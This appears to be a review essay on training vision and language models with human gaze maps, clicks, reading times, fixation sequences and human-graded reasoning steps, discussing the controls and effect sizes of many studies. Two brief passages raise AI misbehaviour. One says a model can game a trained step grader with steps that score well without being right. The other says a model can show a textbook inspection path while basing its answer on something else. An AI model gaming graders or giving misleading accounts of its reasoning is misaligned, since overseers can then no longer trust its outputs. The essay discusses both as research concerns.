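The model's attention map may be as incomplete as the person's gaze or click map. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that they could often give a text classifier very different attention weights and get almost the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the original weights can still be informative when other weights also work, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation.

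Those experiments used small networks with a single layer of attention. Today's models have many layers, and each one mixes information between patches. In the example, Model 2 could copy the height of the 2019 bar into its representation of the 2020 bar and then give weight only to the 2020 bar. It would answer correctly using both bars, as the person did, but neither map would show that both were used.

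The test for a model is the same as for a person: change the information and see whether the answer changes. Salamatian's team masked parts of the charts and measured the accuracy of InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters:

| Chart shown to the model | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and gaze maps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Areas people looked at masked | 60.1% | 59.9% |
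| Other areas masked | 62.9% | 63.7% |

Masking the places people looked at lowered the accuracy of the model trained only on answers by 5.2 percentage points, about twice as much as masking everything else. The model's attention map did not reflect this difference, since its correlation with human gaze was −0.02.

Training on gaze maps raised the correlation to 0.42 and the drop in accuracy from masking those places to 8.0 points. This is good evidence that the training changed what the model used as well as its map. However, masking the other areas also lowered this model's accuracy more, by 4.2 points instead of 2.5, so it still used areas people didn't look at. With the fixated areas masked, it got 60% of questions right, compared with 51% before any training on these charts, so it could answer some from the wording or the rest of the picture. Masked charts look unlike anything in the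 training data, which may account for part of each drop.

### Clicks as a deliberate report

Because eye tracking is slow and expensive, some teams ask people to mark the useful parts of a picture instead. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) introduced an online game for this called ClickMe. A player sees a picture with its label and paints over the parts most useful for recognizing the object. The game gives an image-recognition program only those parts, at roughly double the painted size, and the player scores points if the program recognizes the object within seven seconds. The 1,235 players made about 473,000 maps of 196,000 pictures.

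A click marks what the player judges to be informative, so it can include a part the player noticed peripherally, which a fixation map would miss. It can also leave out features that help people recognize an object without their knowing it, much as shoppers failed to mention the position of the stockings. Players may also choose what would help a computer rather than what they rely on themselves. *Training AI to see more like humans*, an article from the U.S. National Science Foundation, describes the game as encouraging players to think strategically about what the AI needs to see.

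Linsley's team checked the maps by testing whether other people could recognize pictures from the marked parts. They briefly showed 120 people partly hidden pictures and asked whether each contained an animal. Half of the participants saw parts that ClickMe players had marked, and half saw parts that attract attention when people view pictures without a task. The first group performed at their best once 40% of the marked area was visible, about 6% of the picture, while the second group needed the whole picture. The marked parts are therefore enough for recognition, though people may rely on other things when they can see the whole picture.

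Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained image classifiers to make their saliency maps match the ClickMe maps. A saliency map measures how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It comes closer than attention weights to testing which information the model uses, but it covers only tiny changes.

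Before this training, they compared 84 existing networks with the ClickMe maps. Beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched the maps less well. Half of the networks also matched them no better than a single generic map did. This generic map is the average of all the ClickMe maps and mostly marks the center of the picture. Gaze alignment scores need to be compared with an average map too, because people also tend to look at the center of pictures.

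Training on the clicks raised the match between a vision transformer, a common type of image model, and people from 29% to 73%, where 100% is how well groups of people match one another. Fel and colleagues noted that two observers can agree on where the important features are and still use them differently. To test this, they gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, showing between 1% and 100% of the features that players of a related game had marked. They gave the networks the same pictures. As more features became visible, the click-trained transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's did, although it had not been trained on this task.

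That is much better evidence that people and networks use information similarly than matching maps are, because the team changed the same information for both. But the pictures never included the background or any other unmarked part, so the two could still use those parts differently.

### Game players and robots

Game-playing programs and robots can learn by imitating a person's actions, and gaze may indicate what the person was responding to. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, added a gaze penalty to three methods of learning Atari games from human play. The penalty applies when the network responds too weakly to a place the player looked at. Responses to other places are not penalized, which is a sensible way to allow for covert attention.

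In *Using Human Gaze to Improve Robustness Against Irrelevant Objects in Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2020), Heecheol Kim, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi describe a robot that predicted where a human operator would look and chose its movements using only the part of the camera image around that point. This kept irrelevant objects outside that area from affecting its movements, but it also removed anything there that the operator had used through peripheral vision.

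### Gaze that nobody recorded

Much of the gaze data in language-model research comes from software that predicts where people would look. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, list 23 studies that used gaze to improve models, of which 8 used recorded gaze and 15 used predictions. In one of those 15, GPT-4 supplied the labels for predicting which parts of an image people would look at.

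*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) describes GazeReward, a method that also uses predicted gaze. It is for reward models, which estimate how much people would like a chatbot's answer and so guide the chatbot's training. Software predicts reading measures for each word of the prompt and the answer, such as how long a reader would look at it. The reward model receives these predictions as extra input and isn't trained to match a gaze map.

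The software computes these measures from text that the reward model already has, so they contain nothing about how any particular person read the answer. They could still help by passing on what the software learned from other readers' recorded gaze. Replacing them with predictions from software trained on scrambled reading times could test this. If the reward model improved just as much, the recorded gaze would not explain the improvement.

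In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded real gaze for the same purpose, from 24 people who read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. People read preferred answers differently from rejected ones, and the attention weights of several language models correlated more strongly with human reading on the preferred answers. This difference in reading could come from the preference itself or from the wording of the answers. The team also repeated the analysis with predicted gaze, a useful comparison because the predictions depend only on the text. Because at most three people read each answer, the corpus is better suited to checking such predictions than to training a large model.

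Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EYEMULATOR*, combined recorded and predicted gaze to train models that write code, and presented the work at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. From recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java, they calculated how often people fixate each type of code element, such as a loop or a variable declaration, and which types they look at in succession. They used these statistics to generate artificial gaze paths for code that nobody had been recorded reading. During training, each piece of code counted according to

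weight = 1 + 1/log(frequency + 2) + probability of fixation

The middle term, which gives more weight to rare patterns, accounts for most of the gain in code completion. On that task, Llama-3.2, one of the three small models trained, scored 50.9 without the method and 78.0 with it. Its score fell to 56.0 without the middle term, but only to 75.6 without the last term, which comes directly from fixations. In translating Java into C#, the full method raised the score by about 8 points, and removing either term lowered it by 5 to 6.

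Another result suggests a larger role for gaze. With the rest of the method unchanged, gaze statistics from programmers who were writing raised the completion score from 48.9 to 82.8, while those from programmers who were reading raised it only to 52.8. This large difference is hard to reconcile with the small effect of the fixation term, unless the frequencies in the middle term also come from the gaze recordings, but the paper is unclear on this. Random weights would be a good test, but Zhang and colleagues list them as a baseline without reporting their scores.

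### Language models tuned to reading times

For text, the equivalent of a gaze map is a list of how long people looked at each word. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, tuned versions of GPT-2 to such lists from three eye-tracking collections. They predicted the time on each word with

predicted time = b₀ + b₁ × surprisal + b₂ × length + b₃ × rarity

and adjusted the language model's probabilities, and therefore its surprisal, to make the prediction more accurate. They left out words with a reading time of zero and made no allowance for preview of the next word.

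After tuning, the models' surprisal better predicted reading times in texts they had not trained on. Its contribution to the prediction rose by between 2% and 81%, depending on the model and the texts. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the point in training when the models did best on the test texts. When the team instead used random reading times with the same average and spread, predictions improved little or not at all, so the models had learned something from the real readers.

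However, the models became worse at language. Their perplexity rose, meaning they were worse at predicting new text. They were slightly less accurate at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and at supplying the last word of a story, and some wrote more repetitively. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the rise in perplexity but also the improvement in fit.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) had already found that in each of three model families, the smallest model's surprisal fitted human reading times best, although the larger models were better at predicting text. One suggested reason is that large models predict rare words, such as names, better than people can. If so, making a model read more like a person means making it worse at prediction, which is a reasonable trade-off for studying reading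 but a bad one for getting better answers.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, applied the method to sentences that mislead readers, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". People slow down at "remained", where they realize that somebody fed the girl. The study measured reading times without an eye tracker, by having people reveal the text one word at a time. Before tuning, surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 accounted for 7% to 19% of the slowdown just after that point, depending on the type of sentence. After tuning, it accounted for 73% to 83% in sentences the model had not seen. Perplexity on ordinary stories rose from 53 to 80, and accuracy on the grammar test fell from 82% to 80%.

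Yoshida and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions about people from this. If researchers can tune a model however they like, they might be able to make its surprisal fit almost any reading times, and a good fit would then be poor evidence that people slow down because a word is unexpected. Tuning does seem to have limits, though. When the team tried the method on a difficulty that psychologists usually attribute to memory, even the best model reproduced only 22% of the effect.

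### Gains and what they were compared with

| Work | Human data | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | Clicks | Same networks trained without clicks | About 4 points of accuracy for the vision transformer, almost none for another network |
| Saran and colleagues | Recorded gaze | Same learning methods without gaze | Game performance up 95% for the method that copies moves, more for the other two |
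| Salamatian and colleagues | Recorded gaze | Same models trained on answers only | 0.2 to 2.6 points of accuracy |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (GazeReward) | Predicted gaze | Reward models without gaze | More than 10% in accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gaze paths generated from recorded statistics | Same models without gaze weights | Translation score up from 52 to 86 for one model |

These gains can't be compared in size because the tasks and scores differ. Each was also measured only against training that used no human data of this kind. This is a weakness because any map that concentrates a model on a few places might help, whether or not a person looked there. A stronger control would pair each picture with a gaze map recorded from a different picture, or use the same generic map of the center for every picture. Kiegeland and colleagues used a control of this type, random reading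 times, and Saran's and Salamatian's results would be more convincing with one.

The ChartGaze gains are also small in absolute terms. The test set had 922 questions, so an improvement of 1.2 points is about 11 more correct answers. The team trained each model three times, which shows that the gain is repeatable on these questions but doesn't show how much it would vary with other questions.

Still, there is a good case for using a gaze map as a hint about what is relevant. A model trained only on answers has to work out from many examples which parts of a chart matter, and a gaze map helps it find them. The hint should therefore help most when examples are scarce, as it did in ChartGaze. InternVL2-8B gained 3.9 points with a quarter of the training data and 2.6 with all of it. Training on half of the data with gaze maps gave better results than training on all of it without them (66.5% against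 65.4%). ChartGemma, which had already trained on about 123,000 charts, gained only 0.2 points.

A hint that is wrong about some regions can still help if the model can depart from it when the answers require it. In the example of the two bars, that means keeping λ well below 1.84. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for a real dataset, but a trainer can try several values and keep the one that gives the most accurate answers on new problems. The trainer can also reduce λ toward the end of training, or penalize the model only for giving too little attention to places where people looked, as Saran and colleagues did.

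## Training on whole gaze sequences: the 2026 visual reasoning experiment

Gaze maps omit the order in which people looked and show little about why. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) turned the whole sequence of fixations into written reasoning in which each step points to a place in the picture. As controls, they also trained models without gaze and with gaze from the wrong picture. Most work on gaze maps had lacked these controls.

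### Recording people at work

The team tracked the eyes of 58 people over 7,109 trials, made up of 2,312 questions about charts, 2,652 counting tasks and 2,145 searches for something in a picture. People kept their heads on a chin rest and talked through their reasoning. They could zoom in on the place they were looking at and drop markers to keep track of what they had already counted or searched. The question appeared below the picture, and the team discarded fixations outside the picture, so the training data doesn't show when someone reread the question.

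The team did not change or hide parts of the pictures, so the recordings don't show which of the places people looked at affected their answers, or what they took in from parts they didn't look at directly.

### From fixations to written reasoning

A fixation is just a pair of coordinates, so Sarch's team used a large vision-language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to put the reasoning into words. The team gave this annotation model each picture, question and list of fixations, but not the correct answer, which it had to work out from the picture. The model wrote out a solution in steps, each with the coordinates of its evidence, such as "the legend shows tea as a dashed line (810, 95)". It made 25 attempts per trial, and the team threw out attempts with wrong answers, repetition or contradictions.

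The annotation model therefore generated the words, even where the coordinates came from a person. Its explanations of fixations are guesses about what the person was doing there.

Fine-tuning on 6,411 of the trials taught a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to write these solutions from the picture and question alone. Reinforcement learning then trained the model further, without gaze data, on questions from a separate pool of about 117,000. The reward depended 95% on the answer and 5% on the format, which included pointing to at least one place.

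### Six sets of training data

The conditions differ in the annotation model's input and instructions. In the no-gaze condition, the model received only the picture and the question. In the every-fixation condition, it had to write a step for each fixation. In the subset condition, it could leave fixations out but could not point anywhere else. In the hint condition, it used the fixations as a rough guide, placed its points on the objects themselves, and could add places nobody had looked at. Sarch's team calls the model trained in the hint condition the Gaze-Guided Reasoner.

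The shuffled condition was the same as the every-fixation condition, except that it used fixations from a different trial. The raw condition used no annotation model and inserted the person's transcribed speech into the list of fixation coordinates.

The table gives average accuracy on six public tests, two each for charts, counting and search. Gaze alignment is in bits per fixation.

| Training data | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Gaze alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze alignment |
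|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Shuffled gaze | 55.8% | 0.01 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Raw gaze with speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Subset of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a flexible hint | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

(The original model's row shows its accuracy and alignment before any fine-tuning.)

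Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's solutions. Training on the no-gaze data raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and training on the hint data raised it by 9.8, so gaze added 1.1. Nearly all of that gain came from search, where the hint model scored 3.0 points higher than the no-gaze model. It scored 0.7 points higher in counting and 0.5 lower on charts.

The paper's margins of error come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't show whether retraining the models would produce the lead again. After reinforcement learning, the two models tied. Reinforcement learning with pointing but no annotated solutions reached 66.7%, so by that stage even the solutions added only about two points.

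In the hint condition, accuracy was higher with gaze from the right trial than with gaze from the wrong one. With shuffled fixations it was 63.4%, 1.9 points lower than with the right fixations and 0.8 points lower than with none.

Two other small models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B, also did better with the hint data than with the subset, and better with the subset than with every fixation. But the team reports no results for either model trained without gaze, so these comparisons can't show that gaze helped.

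### What bits per fixation measure

Gaze alignment in this experiment is a score for how well the model's points predict where people looked in trials held out from training. To calculate it, the team turned each point into a blurred spot and added a thin, even layer over the whole picture:

density at x = (1 − ε) × (1/M) × Σ spot(x − pₖ) + ε × u

alignment = average over fixations of log₂(density at the fixation ÷ u)

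M is the number of points the model gave, pₖ is the position of each point, u is the density of an even spread over the image, and ε is the share of probability given to that even spread. A score of 0 means that the points predict gaze no better than an even spread, and each extra bit doubles the probability given to the places people looked. After reinforcement learning, the hint model scored 1.15 bits, which means it gave a typical fixated place 2.2 times as much probability as an even spread would. The no-gaze model scored 0.99 bits, or 2.0 times as much.

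For comparison, half of a person's fixations in a trial predicted the other half at 1.97 bits. This is a demanding standard because both halves come from the same person working on the same problem.

Bits per fixation depend heavily on the task. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) reports 3.27 bits for a model trained to predict gaze during search, and 2.15 bits for a version that predicts free viewing of the same images. Scores from different experiments are therefore not comparable.

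For each condition, Sarch and colleagues chose the spot width and value of ε that gave the best score on one set of trials, then used them to score another set. This allows for different styles of pointing, but it also means that the scores in the table are based on slightly different settings. When the team used the same settings for the hint and no-gaze models, the hint model still scored higher in each fifth of the viewing time.

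The score ignores the order and duration of fixations. In a separate check, the hint model's points matched the order of human gaze better than the no-gaze model's did. Order is hard to match, though, and even two halves of one person's fixations had an agreement in order of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The score rises mainly when the model points to places where people looked, whether or not they used what was there. Reinforcement learning that involved no gaze data also raised the no-gaze model's score from 0.71 to 0.99, probably because people tend to look at useful evidence and a model rewarded for right answers learns to cite the same evidence. The model's points also covered more of the picture, and the share of human fixations close to one of them rose from 38% to 52%.

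### A premise nobody looked at

In a constructed example, a line chart shows sales of tea and coffee, and the question is "Were tea sales higher than coffee sales in 2018?" A person looks at the legend, the year and tea's value for that year. They see from the corner of their eye that the coffee line is higher, and answer no.

| Step in a complete solution | Did the person look there? |
|---|---|
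| The legend shows tea as a dashed line | Yes |
| This position on the axis is 2018 | Yes |
| In 2018 the dashed line is at 30 | Yes |
| In 2018 the coffee line is at 45 | No, but they used its height |

The answer doesn't follow without the last step. An annotation model limited to the three fixations can skip that step and state the conclusion, or it can attach the claim about coffee to a point on the tea line. If the filter catches these faults, it may remove the trial from the training data, and the remaining trials will over-represent problems people solved by looking directly at everything.

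Under the hint instructions, the annotation model can add a point on the coffee line because the solution requires that value, so the point is not evidence that the person saw the line.

The alignment score can even penalize the complete solution. The shared settings in Sarch's check were a spot width of 70 on a picture scaled to 1,000 by 1,000, and an ε of 0.4. The center of one such spot is 32.5 times as dense as an even spread. If the model points exactly at the places the person looked, and the spots don't overlap, the scores are

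three fixated places: log₂(0.6 × 32.5 ÷ 3 + 0.4) ≈ 2.79

the same three and the coffee line: log₂(0.6 × 32.5 ÷ 4 + 0.4) ≈ 2.40

Citing the missing premise carries a 0.39-bit penalty, more than twice the hint model's final lead over the no-gaze model. By this measure, the model with the incomplete argument is more humanlike than the other.

### Better-placed claims

The best case for the hint data is that it made the model's reasoning easier to check. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged one randomly chosen claim from each model's answer to each of 1,500 questions. After reinforcement learning, 74.9% of the hint model's claims were supported by the picture and pointed to a spot on or near the right thing, compared with 70.5% for the no-gaze model. Two people also judged 100 of the outputs; one agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol on 86 and the other on 84.

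So the two models were equally accurate, but someone checking the hint model's evidence would more often find it at the location given. This doesn't show that the model relied on that evidence, because a claim can be true and correctly located without affecting the answer. To find out, the team could mask the cited object and see whether the answer changes, as Salamatian and colleagues did with areas of charts.

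The two models also wrote different kinds of reasoning. The table shows how often each behavior appeared after reinforcement learning, as a change from the original model in percentage points:

| Behavior in the written reasoning | Hint | No gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task into steps | +18.7 | −4.1 |
| Using landmarks to navigate | +8.1 | −4.3 |
| Exploring new regions | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Going back over earlier observations | +2.8 | +15.7 |
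| Checking the result | −6.6 | +25.7 |

Sarch and colleagues conclude that the hint model explores more before it answers, while the no-gaze model answers early and then mostly checks. The gaze data may not have caused this difference, because the instructions to the annotation model also differed. Only the hint instructions included a request to use the fixations to guide where it inspected the picture, and such a change in wording can affect how a model writes. Behavior counts for the hint condition with shuffled fixations would help separate the two causes, but the paper reports only that condition's accuracy and alignment. The same model that wrote the training solutions also counted the behaviors, working from the text alone.

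### Why copying every fixation did worse

The every-fixation data left out what people saw without looking directly at it, and Sarch and colleagues give this as a reason for letting the annotation model add places. But their results suggest that the data failed mainly for other reasons.

Using a subset of the fixations instead of all of them raised accuracy by 6.9 points, even though the subset added no new places. Replacing the subset with the hint, which allowed new places, raised accuracy by only another 2.5 points. Excess fixations therefore seem to have reduced accuracy more than missing evidence did.

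Even the 2.5 points may have little to do with covert attention. The annotation model produced the hint data in one stage but the subset data in three, in which it described each fixation, judged its relevance and then wrote the solution. The subset data also had to use the recorded fixation coordinates, which can miss what the person was taking in. For example, someone may recognize a face by looking at the skin below the eyes. The hint instructions asked for points on the objects themselves.

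The shuffled condition is even harder to square with the covert-attention explanation. Fixations from a different picture should be missing far more of the evidence than fixations from the right one, yet accuracy was almost the same, at 55.8% and 55.9%. What hurt was probably having to comment on every item in a long list, whatever the items were. (The paper does not list the shuffled data among the sets it filtered, so the two conditions may have differed in other ways too.)

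Revisits are probably part of the problem. People often look back at things to help themselves remember. For example, *Eye movements reflect capacity-dependent organization of working memory* (Doeller, 2026) reports that when people had to remember three items, those who did well tended to look through the items in a useful order while learning them, and those who did worse revisited them afterward. With four items, the orderly looking appeared mainly in these later revisits.

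A vision-language model keeps the whole picture available as it writes, so it has less need than a person to look again. If it is trained to treat each revisit as a new step in the argument, it may learn to repeat itself. After reinforcement learning, the every-fixation model went back over earlier observations 54.8 percentage points more often than the original model did. Zooming and markers probably spared people some revisits, but probably not all of them.

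The raw condition did worst, but it differed from the others in several ways at once. Some people explained much more than others, and nobody rewrote their speech into a clear argument. The paper doesn't list this data among the filtered sets, so it may include more mistakes. Long runs of coordinates without words may also be hard to learn from, though training on only the coordinates from the hint data still reached 58.6%, compared with 61.9% for only the words.

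The conditions may also have differed in how many solutions survived filtering, but the paper does not report the number for each one. If fewer of the every-fixation solutions passed, that model was trained on fewer examples.

### An experiment that would isolate covert attention

The experimenters would first have to find out which details people used without looking at them. They could make two versions of each chart that differ in one detail, such as whether the coffee line is above or below the tea line in 2018. Each person would see one version, chosen at random, and the experimenters would analyze only the trials in which the person never fixated the coffee line. If the answers still depended on the line's height, people must have used it through peripheral vision. Expectation couldn't explain this, because the rest of the chart would be the same in both versions. Letter probes like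 those of Li and colleagues could suggest which details to test, although attending to a place doesn't prove that what was there affected the answer.

The next step would be to train otherwise identical models on solutions that cite different evidence from these trials:

| Evidence in the solutions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Fixated details only | The baseline |
| Fixated details and the unfixated detail people used | Whether adding covert evidence helps |
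| Fixated details and an unfixated detail that had no effect on answers | Whether any extra detail helps as much |
| Fixated details and one that the annotation model chooses | Whether anyone needs human data to fill the gap |

All four sets would need the same annotation model, instructions, number of solutions and number of steps, with no speech and no revisits. Splitting one step of each baseline solution in two could keep the lengths equal. If the solutions with the covertly used detail produced the most accurate model, copying fixations would be lowering accuracy by leaving out covert evidence. If the annotation model's own choices worked just as well, trainers could fix the problem without measuring covert attention. The final tie between the hint and no-gaze models suggests that this is quite possible.

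Finally, the experimenters would change the coffee line in new charts and see whether each model's answers changed. This would test what the models use as well as what they cite.

### Learning from radiologists in order

Copying gaze in sequence has produced better results in medical models. In *Thinking with Gaze*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on chest X-rays with recordings of radiologists' gaze and dictation. This is a different group from the one that used letter probes. Before answering, the model produces four internal gaze steps. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict which patches of the image a radiologist looked at in each step. In the second, it learns to identify which of 14 findings are present, without any gaze targets.

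The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores an X-ray with a finding above one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows accuracy on CheXpert, an outside set of X-rays:

| Gaze used in training | AUROC | Accuracy on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 55.6% |
| Random patches | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Recorded patches, shuffled | 88.5% | 59.3% |
| Recorded patches in the original order | 90.2% | 62.5% |

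"Shuffled" appears to mean something different here than in Sarch's experiment. The model still learns from the places the radiologist looked at, but in the wrong order. The results therefore suggest that the places help and that their order helps further. But the differences are small, and *Thinking with Gaze* gives no margins of error.

It is also unclear what the order of the gaze represents, because the team grouped the gaze by the sentences being dictated. The sequence may partly reflect the order in which the radiologists reported their findings rather than the order in which they searched.

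This success is consistent with the failure of the every-fixation data, because the method is closer to the hint condition in three respects. It condenses the scanpath heavily, into four steps that each cover several patches. The model doesn't have to invent a reason for any step, and the second stage lets it depart from the gaze if that improves its answers.

Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, make a larger claim for gaze sequences. The team trained their model, GazeX, on more than 30,000 gaze key frames from five radiologists, and then on reports and questions. Many radiologists learn to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order that starts with the airways, and the team wants the model to learn this routine. As evidence that radiologists share a routine, the team had all five read the same 41 X-rays and found that they looked longest at the central part of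 the chest. But the lungs and heart are there, so radiologists would look there longest whatever order they searched in.

GazeX did well at writing reports, answering questions and locating findings. The main comparisons are with other published models, which differ from GazeX in much more than the use of gaze data, so these comparisons can't show how much the gaze data contributed.

Lee and colleagues also argue that doctors can use the model's inspection paths to verify its work. A path can remind a doctor to check a region that the model seems to have skipped. It is less reliable as evidence that the model examined everything on the path, because a model can learn to produce a textbook path and still base its answer on something else. The human paths have the same weakness, since people can look at something without noticing it, as some radiologists did with the gorilla.

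### Models with a fovea

Most vision-language models receive the whole picture in roughly equal detail, so where they point doesn't limit what they can see. Researchers have therefore built models with a simulated fovea to test whether human-like gaze appears when a model's peripheral vision is as poor as a person's.

Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, trained a model to choose where to look in a picture. They blurred the picture away from the model's point of gaze and rewarded it for fixations that helped it describe the scene. It received no human gaze data. To match the blur to human vision, they had 20 people describe pictures after two or four fixations, then adjusted the model until it did about as well from the same fixations. On 147 new pictures, the model looked at text and important objects about as often as 50 human viewers did, and at people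 somewhat less often.

The model's fixations matched people's less closely when the team made its peripheral vision much better or much worse than a person's. Models trained to find the smallest object or to classify the scene also matched less closely. Human fixation patterns therefore seem to depend on both the task and the limits of human eyes. There is less reason to train a model without those limits to copy the patterns, which fits Sarch and colleagues' view that gaze is more useful for guiding a model than as a sequence to reproduce exactly.

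Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) found in *FoAViS* that a scanpath also helps a model more when the model learns it together with the task. Their foveated model learned where to look while learning to classify images or label their parts. It did better than a model trained on random glances, even when the other model was given the learned scanpaths during testing. It also learned to avoid places it had just looked at, without any human examples.

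Models can match where people look without a fovea or any training on gaze. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two ordinary vision-language models to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes. When the search target was present, one model's map correlated with the human search map at 0.73 on average. When it was absent, the correlation was still 0.45, so the model must have known something about where such objects tend to be. But in search, the order of the model's points matched the order of human fixations barely better than a random order did. Matching where people look is therefore weak evidence that a model searches as they do.

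Differences in difficulty provide a better test. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) compared people with three models from one company on displays in which a combination of features defined the target. People found one type of display easier than another because they could filter out some of the items and then check the rest. The models made more errors on the easier type than on any other of these displays. According to the study, the models process the image in a single pass and cannot filter it and look again.

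A foveated model looks repeatedly, but it may still search differently from people. Sarch and colleagues cite *Matched outcomes, divergent gaze* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), which compares foveated models with people, to support the point that equal performance can hide different strategies.

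## Training on spoken and written human reasoning

Speech and writing are already in words, so developers can train a model on them without an annotation model to explain them. People can judge steps that the model has written, or the model can learn to reproduce steps that people have written or said. Gaps in the record of human reasoning matter much more when the model reproduces people's steps than when people judge the model's.

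### Grading a model's steps

In the best-known work on judging, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people graded math solutions written by a version of GPT-4, with one step on each line. Graders marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and made progress, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They usually stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them toward one route. Before starting, graders had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

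The team trained on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions, mostly ones that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. The result was a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these estimates gives a score for the whole solution:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the estimates for a solution's four steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95, the score is their product, about 0.27, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

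To test the reward model, the team had GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 problems and let the reward model pick one, which was right for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent science and math exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large reward model in place of human graders. Grading steps again gave better results than grading only final answers.

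This procedure doesn't require a record of how anyone thinks. Someone who never mentions 3 ÷ 4 while playing the Game of 24 can still confirm that 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) is 24 when a model writes it down. Graders do have to judge the steps correctly, which is easier in school mathematics than in medical diagnosis.

### Replacing the human graders

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for other judges. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step:

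estimated quality of the step = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ continuations tried

If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score only roughly indicates whether the step is valid, because a model can recover from an invalid step or make a mistake after a valid one.

A stronger model can also grade the steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro labeled steps as valid or invalid, and a much smaller model learned from its labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that grades proofs written in ordinary language.

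*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that trained graders usually failed to generalize to harder math and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model can also game a trained grader, for example by finding steps that score well without being right. It proposes checking steps with fixed programs instead, which works only where someone can specify in advance what a step must satisfy.

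### What copying puts in the target

Fine-tuning on human solutions or transcripts trains a model to predict each word of the record, or more exactly each token (a word or piece of a word):

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

The model is trained to predict every token in the record, which leaves out any thoughts the person didn't say or write down. If someone says "six times four is 24", falls silent and then gives the right answer, the model learns to go straight from the remark to the answer. A capable model may be able to work out the missing steps internally, but a weaker one may just learn to give answers without working them out.

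Copying also preserves mistaken explanations. If a shopper said that the stockings on the right felt softest, without mentioning their position, a model would be trained to imitate that fluent, plausible sentence. A grader could object to a bad explanation, but the loss above is calculated the same way for it as for any other text.

The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes the ultimate goal of training on reasoning traces as getting models to reason like humans. In the most direct comparisons so far, however, carefully written human reasoning has been worse training data than reasoning written by models.

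### Human-written against model-written solutions

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 competition-style problems and write down their thinking in great detail. The team fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, on these solutions and tested it on 256 other problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same developer that writes long, exploratory reasoning before it answers.

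| Training solutions (50 in each set) | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 2,591 | 7.8% |
| Fourth version, edited with examples to follow | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| Reasoning model, right answers | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| Reasoning model, right answers, shorter | 2,421 | 19.7% |
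| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.2% |
| Reasoning model, without phrases such as "but wait" | 3,279 | 18.7% |

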